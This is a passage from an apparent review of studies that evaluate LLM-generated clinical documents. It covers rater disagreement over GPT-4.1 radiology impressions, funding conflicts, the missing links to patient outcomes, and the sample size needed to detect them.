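Length explains much of the radiologists' dislike of GPT-4.1. Its impressions averaged 75 words, against 41 for the radiologists' and 34 for the trained model's. Both groups of radiologists scored it about 1.3 out of 3 for conciseness and the others at least 2.7, although they also found it the most complete. The oncologists didn't mind the length. They rated GPT-4.1 slightly clearer than the others and scored the three 2.68, 2.68 and 2.69 for clinical utility.

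A hospital that asked only its radiologists would therefore reject a text that the oncologists liked as much as any other. But the three impressions may not be equally useful, even though their utility scores were identical. When two oncologists rated the same case, Krippendorff's alpha for clinical utility was −0.09, so their scores couldn't have shown a difference between individual impressions. Among the other radiologists, alpha for correctness was 0.03, and they agreed well only on conciseness (0.67), which a reader can judge at a glance.

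The company that makes the trained model funded the study by Phadke and colleagues and employs some of them. The original radiologists may have recognized their own writing, which could explain their slight preference for it. Because the raters only read the impressions, the study can't show which ones a radiologist would have signed without changes, or whether any would have led an oncologist to choose a different treatment.

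### Patient outcomes

None of these studies followed patients to see whether those with better-rated documents had better outcomes. Most couldn't have, because the patients were invented or had already gone home. The table shows what raters judged in each study, what clinicians did, and whether the study connected the two.

| | What raters judged | What clinicians did | Connection reported |
|---|---|---|---|
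| Moramarco and colleagues | Errors and omissions | Editing time | Yes, but the same GPs supplied both |
| Small and colleagues | Quality after editing | Amount of editing | No |
| Song and colleagues | Quality and clinical utility | Writing time | No |
| Takayama and colleagues | Quality, validity for clinical use and harm | Writing time | No |
| Hong and colleagues | Quality of replies | Use of drafts | Yes, with automatic measures |
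| Oss Boll and colleagues | Relevance, fabrication and actionability | Not observed | Only with a model's predictions |
| Phadke and colleagues | Quality, clinical utility and harm | Not observed | No |

Linking scores to outcomes would be hard even with real patients, because clinicians are supposed to correct bad drafts before anyone relies on them. If they do this well, patients with low-scoring drafts will fare no worse than others, and scores will seem unrelated to outcomes even if the rubric measures draft quality perfectly. Researchers would need to score the final text as well as the draft, and account for sicker patients having longer records that are harder to summarize.

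They would also need far more patients than the 100 that Small and colleagues had. Suppose that 2% of patients with high-scoring discharge summaries later suffer a medication error, compared with 3% of those with low-scoring ones. A study would need about 3,800 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.
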